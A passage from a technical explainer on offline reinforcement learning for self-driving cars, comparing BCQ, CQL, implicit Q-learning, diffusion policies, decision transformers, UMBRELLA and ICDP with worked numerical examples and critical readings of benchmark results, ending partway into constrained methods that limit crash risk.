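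BCQ also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. This hardly matters for a familiar situation where the estimates are 5.1 and 4.9. But if the estimates for an unfamiliar situation are 9 and 3, the target uses 3, which steers the policy towards situations that the data cover.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states and no randomness, batch-constrained Q-learning does at least as well as the recorded policy from any state in the data. Traffic involves randomness and infinitely many states, so this proof doesn't cover it. Other drivers can also respond to a recorded action in ways that aren't in the data, and limiting the ego vehicle's own actions doesn't address this.

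BCQ's generative model mostly proposes common actions, which is a more practical weakness. If 1% of drivers handled a situation very well, ten proposals have only about a 10% chance of including what those drivers did. Shi and colleagues add noise to BCQ to widen its search.

### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy free to consider any action and changes the critic instead. In the version that Kumar and colleagues and Guillen-Perez use, training minimises the following, averaged over the recorded transitions:

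α × [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)] + ½ × [Q(s, recorded action) − target]²

The first part is the conservative penalty, and α sets its strength. The second is the usual Bellman error. The log-sum-exponential term is a soft maximum, so it is close to the highest action value in the state. The penalty is large when another action has a much higher value than the recorded one.

For the lorry, with braking valued at 5 and swerving at 9, the soft maximum is log(e⁵ + e⁹) = 9.02, and the penalty is 9.02 − 5 = 4.02. Training lowers each action's value in proportion to its share of the sum e⁵ + e⁹, which is 98.2% for swerving and 1.8% for braking. It also raises the value of braking, the recorded action, by a full unit. With α = 1, a step size of 1 and a target of 5 for braking, the first update lowers the value of swerving by 0.98 to 8.02 and raises that of braking by 0.98 to 5.98.

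From the second update on, the Bellman error pulls the value of braking back towards 5. The value of swerving gets no such correction, because the log has no transition that would give it a target. After three updates, braking is at 5.78 and swerving at 6.36. After five, braking has the higher value, at 5.52 compared with 5.20 for swerving. Braking then settles back to 5, while swerving keeps falling, but more and more slowly. In a real network, changing one value also shifts others, and with continuous steering the algorithm has to estimate the sum from a sample of actions (Guillen-Perez uses ten).

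CQL never learns the true value of swerving. Its updates would have been exactly the same if there had been an empty hard shoulder instead of a barrier and 9 had been the correct value. CQL is based on the assumption that unfamiliar actions are more likely to be overrated than good. This is sensible for a car most of the time, but it can rule out the one manoeuvre that would have avoided a crash.

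Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the critic's estimate for the policy as a whole is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The required α shrinks with more data. The guarantee doesn't cover each action separately, so estimates for common recorded actions can still be too high, as the one for braking briefly was above. The bound applies to total reward, so if a crash barely lowers that reward, a cautious estimate of it is little evidence that the car drives safely.

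In the team's tests on games and simulated robots, CQL often earned two to five times the return of earlier methods. On several datasets recorded from humans, it was the only method that beat cloning. However, CQL can also estimate values too low. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) addresses this by building the critic's target from several recorded steps instead of one, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of what the drivers did. Kim and Oh report clear gains over single-step methods on D4RL, a general benchmark for offline reinforcement learning.

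### Learning only from recorded actions

The simplest way to avoid a wrong value for swerving is never to ask for one. Implicit Q-learning, from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), does this by replacing the maximum over all actions with a value V(s) for the state as a whole. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a long introduction to the field, breaks the method into three parts:

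1. Fit V(s) to the critic's values for the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones.
2. Train the critic towards r + γV(s′), which involves no untried action.
3. Train the policy to copy the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that beat V(s).

The fitting in step 1 uses expectile regression. If u = Q(s, a) − V(s), the loss is τu² when the action's value is above V(s) and (1 − τ)u² when it is below. Suppose the log now contains two equally common ways of approaching the lorry: braking late, worth 5, and easing off early, worth 7. With τ = 0.5, V is the plain average, 6. With τ = 0.7, which *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives as the typical setting, V solves 0.7 × (7 − V) = 0.3 × (V − 5), so it is 6.4. With τ = 0.9, it is 6.8. *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on controlling industrial processes, explains that V approaches the best value that the data support as τ approaches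 1. Here that value is 7, not the 9 for swerving, because the log contains no swerving.

In step 3, each recorded action has a weight of exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). With V = 6.4 and β = 1, easing off early has a weight of e⁰·⁶ = 1.82 and braking late has a weight of e⁻¹·⁴ = 0.25, so easing off early counts about seven times as much. According to *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025), β sets where the policy falls between copying the recorded drivers and always taking the best action. When β is zero, every action has the same weight, so the result is cloning.

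A higher τ isn't always better. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high setting reduced the method's total score by 16.2%, and that leaving out reward normalisation, which rescales rewards to a standard range, reduced the score by 17.2%. In driving data, a high τ may also cause the critic to overrate actions that succeeded by luck. If a driver pulled out without looking and met no traffic, the recorded outcome is good, and with few similar examples the critic can't distinguish luck from good judgement.

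### Which remedy for which recordings

The choice of method depends mostly on how varied the recorded driving is. BCQ suits a narrow log of competent driving, where the estimated value of almost any unusual action is a guess. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested offline methods on Atari games, each recorded from a single policy, and found that methods that ignored extrapolation error did poorly on this uniform data. A version of BCQ for fixed sets of actions did best, which makes it a natural candidate for driving policies that choose from a list of trajectories.

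Implicit Q-learning needs a log in which drivers handled similar situations both well and badly. If everyone braked in the same way, it has nothing to reweight and behaves much like cloning. CQL is more flexible with mixed data because it can still choose a rarely recorded action when the evidence for it is strong, but α must be set high enough to correct the overestimates without making the car drive too cautiously. None of the three methods can show that an untried manoeuvre is good.

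### CQL on Waymo's recordings

Guillen-Perez used cloning and CQL to train policies on about 200,000 scenarios of recorded human driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The best cloned policy and the CQL policy used the same Transformer, a type of network that relates every item in its input to every other. He then tested both in Waymax on 1,000 scenarios that neither had seen in training.

The CQL policy succeeded in 54.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.3% for the cloned Transformer. It collided in 4.1%, compared with 31.1%, and never left the road, whereas the cloned Transformer left it in 0.7%. Two simpler cloned networks succeeded in only 5.2% and 11.5%. Guillen-Perez describes the cloned Transformer drifting off a straight road in one scenario and driving in circles in dense traffic in another. The abstract reports that CQL's success rate was 3.2 times higher and its collision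 rate 7.4 times lower, but the rates in the results table give ratios of 3.1 and 7.6.

The CQL policy neither succeeded nor crashed in 41.5% of the scenarios. This group would include cars that stopped short or ran out of time, so some of the policy's safety may come from not getting very far. That can't be the whole explanation, since about 51% of the cloned policy's runs also ended without success, a collision or a road departure. The definition of success is also a little unclear. The CQL policy reached the goal in only 53.2% of scenarios, slightly fewer than it succeeded in, so success can't simply mean reaching the goal without crashing.

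Both policies also receive route points taken from the path the human driver went on to follow. The comparison between them is fair, but a car on the road would not have these points, and both policies might do worse without them.

The weakness of the cloned policy is a bigger reason for doubt. Its collision rate was 31.1%, while the cloned policies that Fu and colleagues tested in Waymax collided in only 4.6% or 11.2% of drives, depending on how they represented actions. The two studies differ in their inputs and test conditions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that cloning can do much better than it did here. CQL's 4.1% is close to Fu and colleagues' best cloned result.

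The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the conservative penalty, because the CQL policy learned from a reward and the cloned policies did not. To separate the effect of the penalty from that of the reward, Guillen-Perez would have needed to train an ordinary offline critic, BCQ, or implicit Q-learning on the same reward. He mentions that his early training runs diverged before he settled on the final combination of data filtering, normalisation and reward.

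The discount factor of 0.95 also makes the policy short-sighted. At ten steps a second, a reward three seconds away counts for about a fifth of its full value, and many overtakes last longer than that. The results are encouraging for using CQL to train on human logs, but 1,000 scenarios of a few seconds each are far too few to establish a crash rate for real roads. Guillen-Perez is an independent researcher who used Waymo's public data, although Guo and colleagues credit this study to "the Waymo team".

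### Copying an expert instead of the recorded driver

Adding a cloning term to training can also keep a policy near sensible actions. This works badly if the dataset includes crashes, because the term then rewards copying them. Noguchi and Yamamoto, whose dataset included many deliberate failures, solved this by keeping the policy close to an expert instead of the driver who produced the data.

They worked with a camera-based policy in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders realistic images from the nuScenes recordings of real traffic. For each moment in their simulated dataset, they find the two nearest points on the path that the human driver took in the original recording. They interpolate between the human's trajectories from those two points, and then pick the closest match among the policy's 4,096 stored trajectories. If noise has pushed the car half a metre towards the kerb, this "pseudo-expert"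 trajectory starts from where the car is now and follows the human's line. In slightly simplified form, training maximises

A(s, a) × log π(a | s) + α × log π(a_E | s)

π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, A(s, a) is the critic's estimate of how much better that action is than the policy's average, and a_E is the pseudo-expert trajectory. This α sets how strongly the policy is pulled towards the expert and is unrelated to CQL's penalty.

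Noguchi and Yamamoto tested the policies in 137 ordinary scenes and in 20 emergency scenes, where another vehicle cuts in, approaches head-on or blocks the lane. They built their own model on VADv2, which, like UniAD, was trained by imitation.

| Policy | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Collisions, emergency scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, imitation | 61.3% | 57.4% | 83.0% |
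| VADv2, imitation | 73.0% | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| VADv2, copying the pseudo-expert only | 66.4% | 31.8% | 38.2% |
| Offline reinforcement learning, pulled towards the recorded driver | 69.3% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| Offline reinforcement learning, pulled towards the pseudo-expert | 51.1% | 52.8% | 29.9% |
| The same method, with random driving in the data | 35.8% | 72.0% | 74.7% |

Offline reinforcement learning with the pseudo-expert has the best overall balance, but most of its improvement in emergencies doesn't come from reinforcement learning. Copying the pseudo-expert alone cut collisions there from 65.9% to 38.2%, and adding the critic brought them down to 29.9%. The critic's larger contribution was in ordinary scenes, where the share of the route completed rose from 31.8% to 52.8%. A policy that crashes in half of all ordinary scenes is also nowhere near ready for a road, however well it compares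 with the others. (The simulator also counts contact with barriers and road edges, which raises all the figures.)

The policy trained to stay close to the recorded driver's actions had the fewest emergency collisions, but it completed only 16% of its routes. Noguchi and Yamamoto call it overly conservative.

Changing α gives some of the most direct evidence of extrapolation error in driving. With no pull towards the pseudo-expert, emergency collisions rose to 87.3% and route completion fell to 21.6%, which the paper attributes to the policy exploiting actions that the critic overrated. Values of α between 0.1 and 0.4 kept emergency collisions between 28.1% and 35.9%. At 1.0 they rose again to 48.8%, probably because the pseudo-expert's trajectory comes from the original recording, which doesn't include the emergency. When the simulator puts a stationary van in the lane, that trajectory may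 run straight into it, and the critic has to outweigh the pull towards it.

The mixture of drivers in the data mattered about as much. The team recorded VAD, an earlier imitation-trained model, driving with different amounts of random noise in its planned path. With α at 0.2, the policy trained on data with a noise level of 0.2 had emergency collisions in 45.0% of runs, compared with 69.4% for a noise level of 0.4 and 28.1% for an equal mixture of the two. The policy trained on purely random driving had them in 74.2% of runs, although it completed 67% of its routes in ordinary scenes.

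To explain this, Noguchi and Yamamoto suggest that random data make the critic overvalue continuing straight ahead, because it looks good next to all the pointless swerving. Data from a consistent but flawed driver repeatedly link the same few actions with collisions, which they think teaches the critic to value stopping. They conclude that the best data combine near-optimal driving with mistakes from which the car can recover.

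The fuller results in their appendix fit this only loosely. Replacing one-twelfth of the best mixture with random driving doubled emergency collisions to 56.5%. Adding VAD's least noisy driving to the same mixture raised them to 51.2%, even though that driving alone gave 30.6%. Raising the crash penalty from 10 to 20 also increased emergency collisions, from 28.1% to 37.2%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there were 20 emergency scenes and one figure for each setting. The data clearly affect how boldly the policy drives, but these experiments don't show how to choose them.

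### Diffusion policies and rare crashes

Many offline methods use a policy that outputs a single best action with some spread around it. This suits driving poorly, because there are often two good options with a bad one in between. If half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action steers straight into it. A diffusion policy can represent both options. It starts with random noise and removes it in several steps, guided by the current state, to produce one action. Different starting noise can lead to passing on the left or the right.

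A diffusion policy can also generate actions unlike anything in the data, and if a critic then picks the best of them, extrapolation error returns. DiDrive, the system that Guo and colleagues built, reduces this risk by reweighting the recorded actions. It first trains a diffusion policy on the log. It then estimates a weight w for each recorded action, which is higher if a better policy would take that action more often, and aims for a policy proportional to

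w(s, a) × (probability of a in the recorded data)

Suppose 80% of drivers behind a slow car brake late and 20% ease off early. If braking late has a weight of 0.5 and easing off early has a weight of 3, multiplying each share by its weight gives 0.4 and 0.6, so the new policy eases off early 60% of the time. An action with zero probability in the data stays at zero, whatever its weight.

Guo and colleagues apply these weights during the diffusion policy's denoising by training another network, g, to minimise w × e⁻ᵍ + g. For a single action, the minimum is at g = log w. The slope of g steers each denoising step towards actions with higher weights. When driving, the system generates 32 candidate actions and takes the one with the highest average score from a group of critics, a procedure similar to BCQ's.

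The weights depend on the critic's values, and heavy-tailed rewards, such as the rare 100-point penalties for crashing and leaving the road, can destabilise those values. DiDrive limits this by capping the influence of extreme samples, discouraging very large values and averaging the networks over many updates. The cap may make the policy learn less from crashes, which account for most of the extreme samples in driving data and are what the policy most needs to learn from.

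The system also has an encoder that gives more weight to nearby threats. Its formula for surrounding vehicles gives zero weight to any behind the car, so only the laser scan can reveal a faster vehicle coming up in the next lane when the car pulls out.

Guo and colleagues trained all the methods on 1.1 million steps from one CARLA town, of which 80% came from expert policies and 20% from random ones. They tested each method for 100 episodes per setting, in that town and in an unfamiliar one. With 60 other vehicles, the results were:

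| Method | Success, training town | Distance | Success, unfamiliar town | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiDrive | 85% | 254 m | 81% | 283 m |
| Diffusion-QL (diffusion policy trained with a critic) | 77% | 222 m | 66% | 199 m |
| CQL | 74% | 245 m | 70% | 145 m |
| TD3-BC (critic plus a cloning term) | 72% | 238 m | 35% | 251 m |
| Implicit Q-learning | 33% | 237 m | 58% | 264 m |
| OptiDICE (reweighting without diffusion) | 17% | 113 m | 7% | 78 m |
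| QGPO (diffusion guided by a critic) | 9% | 103 m | 49% | 58 m |

A run counts as a success here if the car doesn't crash or leave the road within 1,000 steps, so a car can score well by hardly moving. In the unfamiliar town, QGPO had a 49% success rate but drove an average of only 58 metres. DiDrive's longer distances show that it didn't succeed by hardly moving. CQL's success rate fell by only four points in the unfamiliar town, but it drove 100 metres less, which looks like the excessive caution that its penalty can cause.

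Among the baselines, implicit Q-learning and QGPO did much better in the unfamiliar town than in the one they had trained on, while TD3-BC did much worse. These odd results may reflect unstable training more than the merits of the methods, and Guo and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated training runs. The baselines don't include BCQ.

DiDrive's eight-point lead over Diffusion-QL in the training town could be due to chance, since each was tested on only 100 episodes (the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 19 points). The evidence is stronger across both towns and all three traffic densities, where DiDrive succeeded in 521 of 600 episodes, compared with 479 for CQL and 477 for Diffusion-QL. That gap is too large to be explained by chance variation between episodes, but it could still come from one lucky training run.

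Guo and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. With 60 vehicles, removing the reweighting and its stabilising measures cut success from 85% to 44%. But a version that kept them and used a plain encoder reached 78%, almost the same as the 77% of Diffusion-QL, the strongest baseline, so DiDrive's lead seems to depend on how it encodes the scene. The encoder also needs both of its parts, since adding only the one that amplifies nearby threats lowered success to 67%. In the same comparison, the full system's results for 40 vehicles are identical to those from the unfamiliar town, apparently because of a copying error, so the figures at that density are unreliable.

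## Allowing for other drivers' reactions

A policy that stays close to recorded actions can still choose a manoeuvre that no recorded driver tried in the same traffic. Suppose the ego vehicle is joining a motorway as another car comes up beside it. The recorded driver slowed down and merged behind the other car, which kept its speed. A policy trained on this recording proposes to accelerate and merge in front.

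The log contains thousands of merges in front of another car, so BCQ, CQL and implicit Q-learning would probably all treat merging as familiar. But in most of those merges, the other driver slowed down or had already left a gap. This recording shows only how the other driver responded to a car that gave way. It leaves open the question posed in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021): "If I take action X, what will agent B do?"

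Human drivers mostly merge in front of another car when they expect its driver to let them in. They can judge this from cues that may not be in the log, such as a flash of headlights. Merging in front therefore looks safer in the log than it would be for a policy that can't see those cues. This wouldn't be a problem if the state included the other driver's intentions, because the critic could then learn when merging in front works.

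### Copying drivers who were lucky

A decision transformer, another kind of offline policy, is especially vulnerable to this problem. It learns to predict the recorded driver's next action from the recent states and actions and the total reward the driver went on to earn. An engineer then specifies a high total reward, and the network outputs the action that usually came before such a reward. It treats every high-scoring drive as a good example, including those that scored well by luck, although it has no critic that could overrate an untried swerve.

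Suppose half the recorded drivers merge behind, which always gives a return of 8. The other half merge in front, which gives 10 in 90% of cases and a crash with a return of −100 in the rest, for an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Every driver who got 10 merged in front, so a policy conditioned on a return of 10 always merges in front and averages −1 instead of 8. More data wouldn't help, because the crashes have a different return and don't affect what the network learns to do for a return of 10.

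Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove that such a policy can reliably reach a target only if selecting the drives that reached it leaves the odds of chance events unchanged. The target of 10 fails this test, because the other driver gave way in every drive that returned 10 but in only 90% of all merges in front. Their method, ESPER, groups drives by what the recorded driver did, regardless of chance events, and labels each drive with its group's average return. Every merge in front would then be labelled −1, and a policy asked for 8 would merge behind.

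In a version of Connect Four with a randomised opponent, ESPER scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for a decision transformer and 0.61 for CQL. It was less successful in the driving tests that Li, Nie and colleagues (2023) report in *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*. They suggest that long, complex drives make ESPER's groups hard to learn.

Their own method, UNREST, looks for the moments when chance matters. One network predicts the future return from the history up to the last action, and another makes the same prediction with the new state included. The uncertainty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

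u = D_KL(p(return | history, new state) ‖ p(return | history))

Suppose both predictions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 2. If the other car brakes and the expected return rises from 8 to 10, u is 2² / (2 × 2²) = 0.5. If little happens and the expected return rises only to 8.2, u is 0.005.

UNREST labels a step uncertain when u exceeds a threshold. Between uncertain steps, it sets a high target return that counts rewards only up to the next uncertain step. In uncertain stretches, it drops the target and copies the recorded driver. At the merge, it would therefore do what drivers usually did there, and resume aiming for a high return once the other car's behaviour was clear.

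Li and colleagues trained UNREST on 30 hours of driving by CARLA's built-in autopilot. Its driving score, which covers safety, efficiency and comfort, was 63.5 in a training town and 62.9 in an unfamiliar one, while the best competing methods scored 58.3 and 56.4. The original decision transformer scored 55.2 and 47.6. UNREST's scores varied by three or four points across three training runs, so its lead over the closest competitors is less certain than its lead over the original decision transformer.

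*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced the SPLT Transformer, which plans for the worst behaviour it predicts from other road users. In a comparison with other methods, it committed the fewest infractions but completed only 37% of its routes in the training town, because it often stood still.

UNREST scored well below the 74.0 and 75.3 of the autopilot that produced its data. This may be partly because it isn't designed to improve on the recorded driver in uncertain moments, which include most close interactions. Its uncertainty measure, u, also doesn't separate events that the ego vehicle can influence from those it can't. A traffic light about to change raises u in the same way as a driver deciding whether to give way.

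### Predicting the reaction

Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues (2021), in *UMBRELLA*, take on the "what will agent B do?" question directly. They train a model that predicts the next traffic scene from the current one, the ego vehicle's action and a hidden variable, z, which represents how the other drivers happen to behave. The system then plans in four steps:

1. Draw several values of z, and keep each one fixed for a whole predicted drive, since drivers seldom change style from one moment to the next.
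2. For each predicted drive, let a cloned policy propose actions, add some noise, and have the model predict how traffic responds.
3. Add up the predicted rewards, plus an estimate of the reward beyond the planning horizon.
4. Average the action sequences, giving much more weight to those with high rewards, then carry out the first action and plan again.

UMBRELLA uses several copies of each network, trained from different starting points. Their predictions tend to differ where there is little data. The standard version averages the predicted rewards without subtracting a penalty for these differences. A pessimistic version, UMBRELLA-P, plans using only the drives from the copy that predicts the lowest total reward.

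The weighting in step 4 could bring back some of the luck problem. If the ego vehicle merges in front of another driver in two predicted drives and that driver gives way in only one, that drive gets a higher reward and more weight in the average. UMBRELLA-P guards against an overoptimistic network, but it still gives luckier drives more weight within the copy it selects.

The team tested left turns across a busy CARLA junction, with 30 scenarios per setting. From familiar starting positions, UMBRELLA succeeded in 63% of scenarios, compared with 27% for MBOP, a similar planner whose model predicts only one future. From unfamiliar positions, the rates were 43% and 20%. UMBRELLA-P succeeded in 50% of scenarios from familiar positions and 53% from unfamiliar ones. This may mean that pessimism helps when data are scarce, but UMBRELLA-P's 10-point lead over UMBRELLA from unfamiliar positions amounts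 to only three scenarios. The cloned policy never succeeded on its own.

On recorded motorway traffic, UMBRELLA avoided collisions in 60% of drives, compared with 50% for MBOP. The other cars replayed their recorded paths without reacting to the planner. UMBRELLA-P had more collisions than UMBRELLA because cars behind drove into it when it stayed cautiously in its lane. All the planners earned a higher average reward than the human drivers, who never crashed, so better predictions of traffic can't make up for a poor reward function.

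### Separating the ego vehicle's action from the reaction

*Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026), from the truck maker TRATON and KTH, a university in Stockholm, presents the Interaction-Constrained Drive Policy (ICDP). ICDP penalises the policy during training for proposing manoeuvres that don't fit with what the surrounding traffic did in the recording, rather than predicting how other drivers would react.

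The method starts from the joint probability of the ego vehicle's path and the other road users' paths in a given scene. Replacing the recorded ego path with a new one, while leaving the others as recorded, usually gives a less probable combination. Selim and colleagues split the logarithm of that loss into two parts:

total loss = Δ_E + Δ_I

Δ_E = log [p(recorded ego path) / p(new ego path)]

Δ_I = log [p(others' paths | recorded ego path) / p(others' paths | new ego path)]

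All the probabilities come from the log and apply to the given scene. Δ_E measures how unusual the new path is on its own. Δ_I, which Selim and colleagues call interaction distribution shift, measures how much less likely the other drivers' recorded behaviour is alongside the new path.

For the merge, suppose that 60% of recorded drivers in this scene merge behind and 40% merge in front. When they merge behind, the other car keeps its speed in 90% of cases. When they merge in front, it does so in only 5%. Again, these figures are invented. The recorded combination, merging behind while the other car keeps its speed, has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Merging in front while the other car keeps its speed has a probability of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The total loss is log(0.54 / 0.02) = 3.30, which splits into:

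Δ_E = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

Δ_I = log(0.9 / 0.05) = 2.89

Most of the loss from merging in front comes from other drivers' reactions. A method that checks only the ego vehicle's path would leave these out, calculate a loss of only 0.41, and rate the merge as largely acceptable.

Real paths have too many dimensions to estimate these probabilities directly, so ICDP trains two classifiers. The joint classifier receives the ego path and the others' recorded paths, and learns to tell recorded ego paths from ones the policy proposed. The ego classifier does the same using only the ego path. In theory, a perfectly trained classifier outputs the logarithm of how many times more likely an example is to be recorded than proposed. Subtracting the ego classifier's output from the joint classifier's removes the part that depends on the ego path alone.

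If the policy proposes merging in front 80% of the time, perfect classifiers would give these outputs for a scene in which the other car keeps its speed:

| | Merging behind (recorded) | Merging in front (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint classifier | 1.57 | −3.11 |
| Ego classifier | 1.10 | −0.69 |
| Difference | 0.47 | −2.42 |

Δ_I is the gap between the two differences, 0.47 + 2.42 = 2.89. The policy's 80% cancels out only if both classifiers train on the same proposed paths. Real classifiers are imperfect, so they only estimate Δ_I.

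The policy itself is a diffusion model that plans 3.2 seconds ahead. Five critics score each proposed path, and ICDP uses their average minus one standard deviation, which lowers the value of paths they disagree about. Training then maximises, on average:

value − λ_E × (ego penalty) − λ_I × max(Δ_I − ε, 0) − λ_BC × (cloning loss)

Each λ sets the strength of its term, and ε is the amount of interaction shift allowed without penalty. Suppose the critics assign a value of 8 to merging in front and 6 to merging behind, with λ_I = 1 and ε = 0.5. Ignoring the ego and cloning terms, merging in front scores 8 − 2.39 = 5.61, so merging behind is the better choice. If the critics assigned merging in front a value of 9, it would score 6.61 and be the better choice despite the penalty. Selim and colleagues first define a strict limit on the total loss, but they train with penalties, which a high enough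 value can outweigh.

The joint classifier's input includes what the other road users did next, so it can only be used during training. On the road, the policy relies on what it learned then.

### What the constraint adds

Selim and colleagues trained three policies on nuPlan recordings with the same network: a cloned policy, an offline reinforcement learning policy without the interaction constraint, and ICDP. They left the rule-based planner PDM-Closed out of their main comparison, but *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) reports PDM-Closed's scores on the same test sets. All scores are out of 100. In the tests, the other cars either follow nuPlan's car-following rule ("reactive") or repeat their recorded movements.

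| Test set and traffic | Cloning | Offline learning, no constraint | ICDP | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, replayed | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.3 | 92.84 |
| Val14, reactive | 82.4 | 83.4 | 84.3 | 92.12 |
| Test14-Hard, replayed | 78.42 | 78.75 | 78.34 | 65.08 |
| Test14-Hard, reactive | 68.21 | 70.07 | 72.87 | 75.19 |
| Test14-Random, replayed | 91.98 | 90.74 | 93.33 | 90.05 |
| Test14-Random, reactive | 82.71 | 83.02 | 86.34 | 91.63 |

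Among the three learned policies, ICDP scores best in five of the six settings. It scores lowest in replayed traffic on Test14-Hard, but all three are within half a point there. Its clearest gains over unconstrained offline learning are in reactive traffic on the two Test14 sets, at 2.8 and 3.3 points. Selim and colleagues conclude that the constraint is particularly helpful when other cars respond. But on Val14, the gain is smaller in reactive traffic (0.9 points) than in replayed traffic (1.9 points).

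Each learned policy's score is an average over ten checkpoints, saved copies of the policy taken 2,000 training steps apart. On Test14-Hard with reactive traffic, the standard deviation across checkpoints is 2.0 points for ICDP and 1.1 for the unconstrained policy. These deviations only measure how much the scores vary during training. If the team trained each policy again from scratch, a gain of one or two points could easily disappear.

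PDM-Closed beats ICDP in four of the six settings, including all three with reactive traffic. It proposes paths along the lane centre, simulates each one using a car-following rule, and picks the best. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), which introduced it, reports that this raised the closed-loop score to 92–93, from 76–77 with the car-following rule alone.

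PDM-Closed may benefit from nuPlan's reactive cars following the same kind of rule as it does. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced those cars with ones that had learned to drive from recordings. PDM-Closed's Test14-Hard score then fell from 75.19 to 67.33, while the score of Diffusion Planner, a learned policy, rose from 68.83 to 75.70. These tests predate ICDP, so its performance in this traffic is unknown.

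ICDP isn't the strongest learned planner on Test14-Hard with reactive traffic either. *ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.61 for its own planner and lists 77.61 for a version of the *G2DP* (2026) planner. These planners differ from ICDP in many ways, so the comparison with the same network is better evidence of the constraint's effect. In replayed traffic on the two Test14 sets, Selim and colleagues' cloned policy already beat all the earlier planners in their main comparison, so ICDP's lead over those planners can't come from the constraint alone.

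Selim and colleagues also drove a full-size truck with ICDP on a snow-covered test track. The truck followed a vehicle ahead, dealt with being overtaken, and drove curved stretches with no traffic nearby. They describe the results as qualitative. For these trials, they don't report how many runs they made, how often a human intervened, or how another policy performed, so the results show that the system can run on a real truck but not that the constraint makes it safer.

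### Are recorded reactions a fair standard?

ICDP evaluates a new manoeuvre using other drivers' reactions to the original one. In the merge, the other car kept its speed, perhaps because the recorded driver gave way. If the ego vehicle had merged in front, the other driver would probably have braked, as 95% did in the invented log. The penalty is large here because other drivers usually adapt, so it may discourage a merge that would have gone smoothly.

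The penalty can also miss danger. Suppose other cars keep their speed in 90% of cases, whatever the ego vehicle does. Then Δ_I is log(0.9 / 0.9) = 0, and merging in front of another car incurs no interaction penalty even though that car will rarely make room. The critics would have to detect this danger. Δ_I roughly measures how much a manoeuvre depends on other drivers doing something different, not the risk of a crash. Selim and colleagues prove that, averaged over the reactions that accompany the recorded path, Δ_I equals the divergence between how others behave alongside the recorded path and how they behave alongside the new one.

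Recorded reactions contain clues about other drivers' intent, which is the best argument for using them. If a driver kept their speed because they were never going to give way, the recording is evidence of that, and the policy should be less likely to merge in front in similar scenes. But if they kept their speed only because the ego vehicle yielded, the recording doesn't show what they would have done otherwise. The classifiers can't distinguish these cases because they look the same in the log.

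The score of a recorded human drive depends on how the surrounding traffic behaves. On Test14-Hard, the human's path scores 85.96 when the other cars also replay their recordings, but only 68.80 when they follow nuPlan's car-following rule. In Peng and colleagues' more realistic traffic, it scores 85.85. This experiment keeps the ego path and changes the traffic, while ICDP does the opposite. In both cases, the unchanged part of the recording can be a poor guide to how drivers would behave once the other part has changed.

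Some evidence suggests that ICDP is too cautious where it needs other drivers' cooperation. On InterPlan, a benchmark of rare and difficult scenes, it scored 62.7 overall, slightly above the 61.82 of Flow Planner, the best earlier method in the comparison. It did better than the others with jaywalkers and in heavy traffic. But in scenes where the car has to nudge around an obstacle, it scored 51.8, far below Flow Planner's 72.96. Selim and colleagues don't report InterPlan results for the unconstrained policy, so the constraint may not be the cause.

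PDM-Closed also struggles with such scenes. It had the best overall score of the planners tested in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), which introduced InterPlan, but that score was only 42%. That figure isn't directly comparable with ICDP's 62.7, because published InterPlan scores vary widely between papers. Diffusion Planner, for example, scores 52.90 in Selim and colleagues' results and 24.71 in Pei and colleagues'.

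## Limiting crash risk when training offline

With a limit on expected cost, the designer doesn't have to choose a crash penalty, but applying the limit requires an estimate of how much cost a new policy would incur. An offline learner has to make this estimate from recordings of other drivers because, unlike an online learner, it can't count its own crashes.

### When a dangerous policy looks safe

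Most constrained methods train a second critic, Q_c(s, a), to estimate the total future cost of an action. Like the reward critic, it has extrapolation error, but here the dangerous error is underestimation.

Suppose ten untried manoeuvres each have a true expected cost of 0.03, the limit is 0.02, and the cost critic's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each manoeuvre has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the limit, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten will. If the reward critic assigns that manoeuvre a high value, the policy will choose it.

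*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo et al., 2023) points out that a constant error matters more in cost estimates than in reward estimates. A reward critic that overestimates every action by 2 still ranks them correctly, so the policy doesn't change. But the cost estimate is compared with a fixed limit. If the critic underestimates every cost by 0.015, a policy with a true cost of 0.03 appears to cost 0.015 and wrongly passes any limit between those two values. Overestimating costs rules out safe policies and may leave a car that barely moves.

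### Raising the price of cost

The most common way to enforce a limit is to charge for cost and keep adjusting the price. The Lagrangian combines reward and cost in one formula:

L(π, λ) = expected total reward − λ × (expected total cost − d)

Here d is the limit and λ, the multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. The policy π trains to maximise L, and after each round the price changes:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (estimated cost − d))

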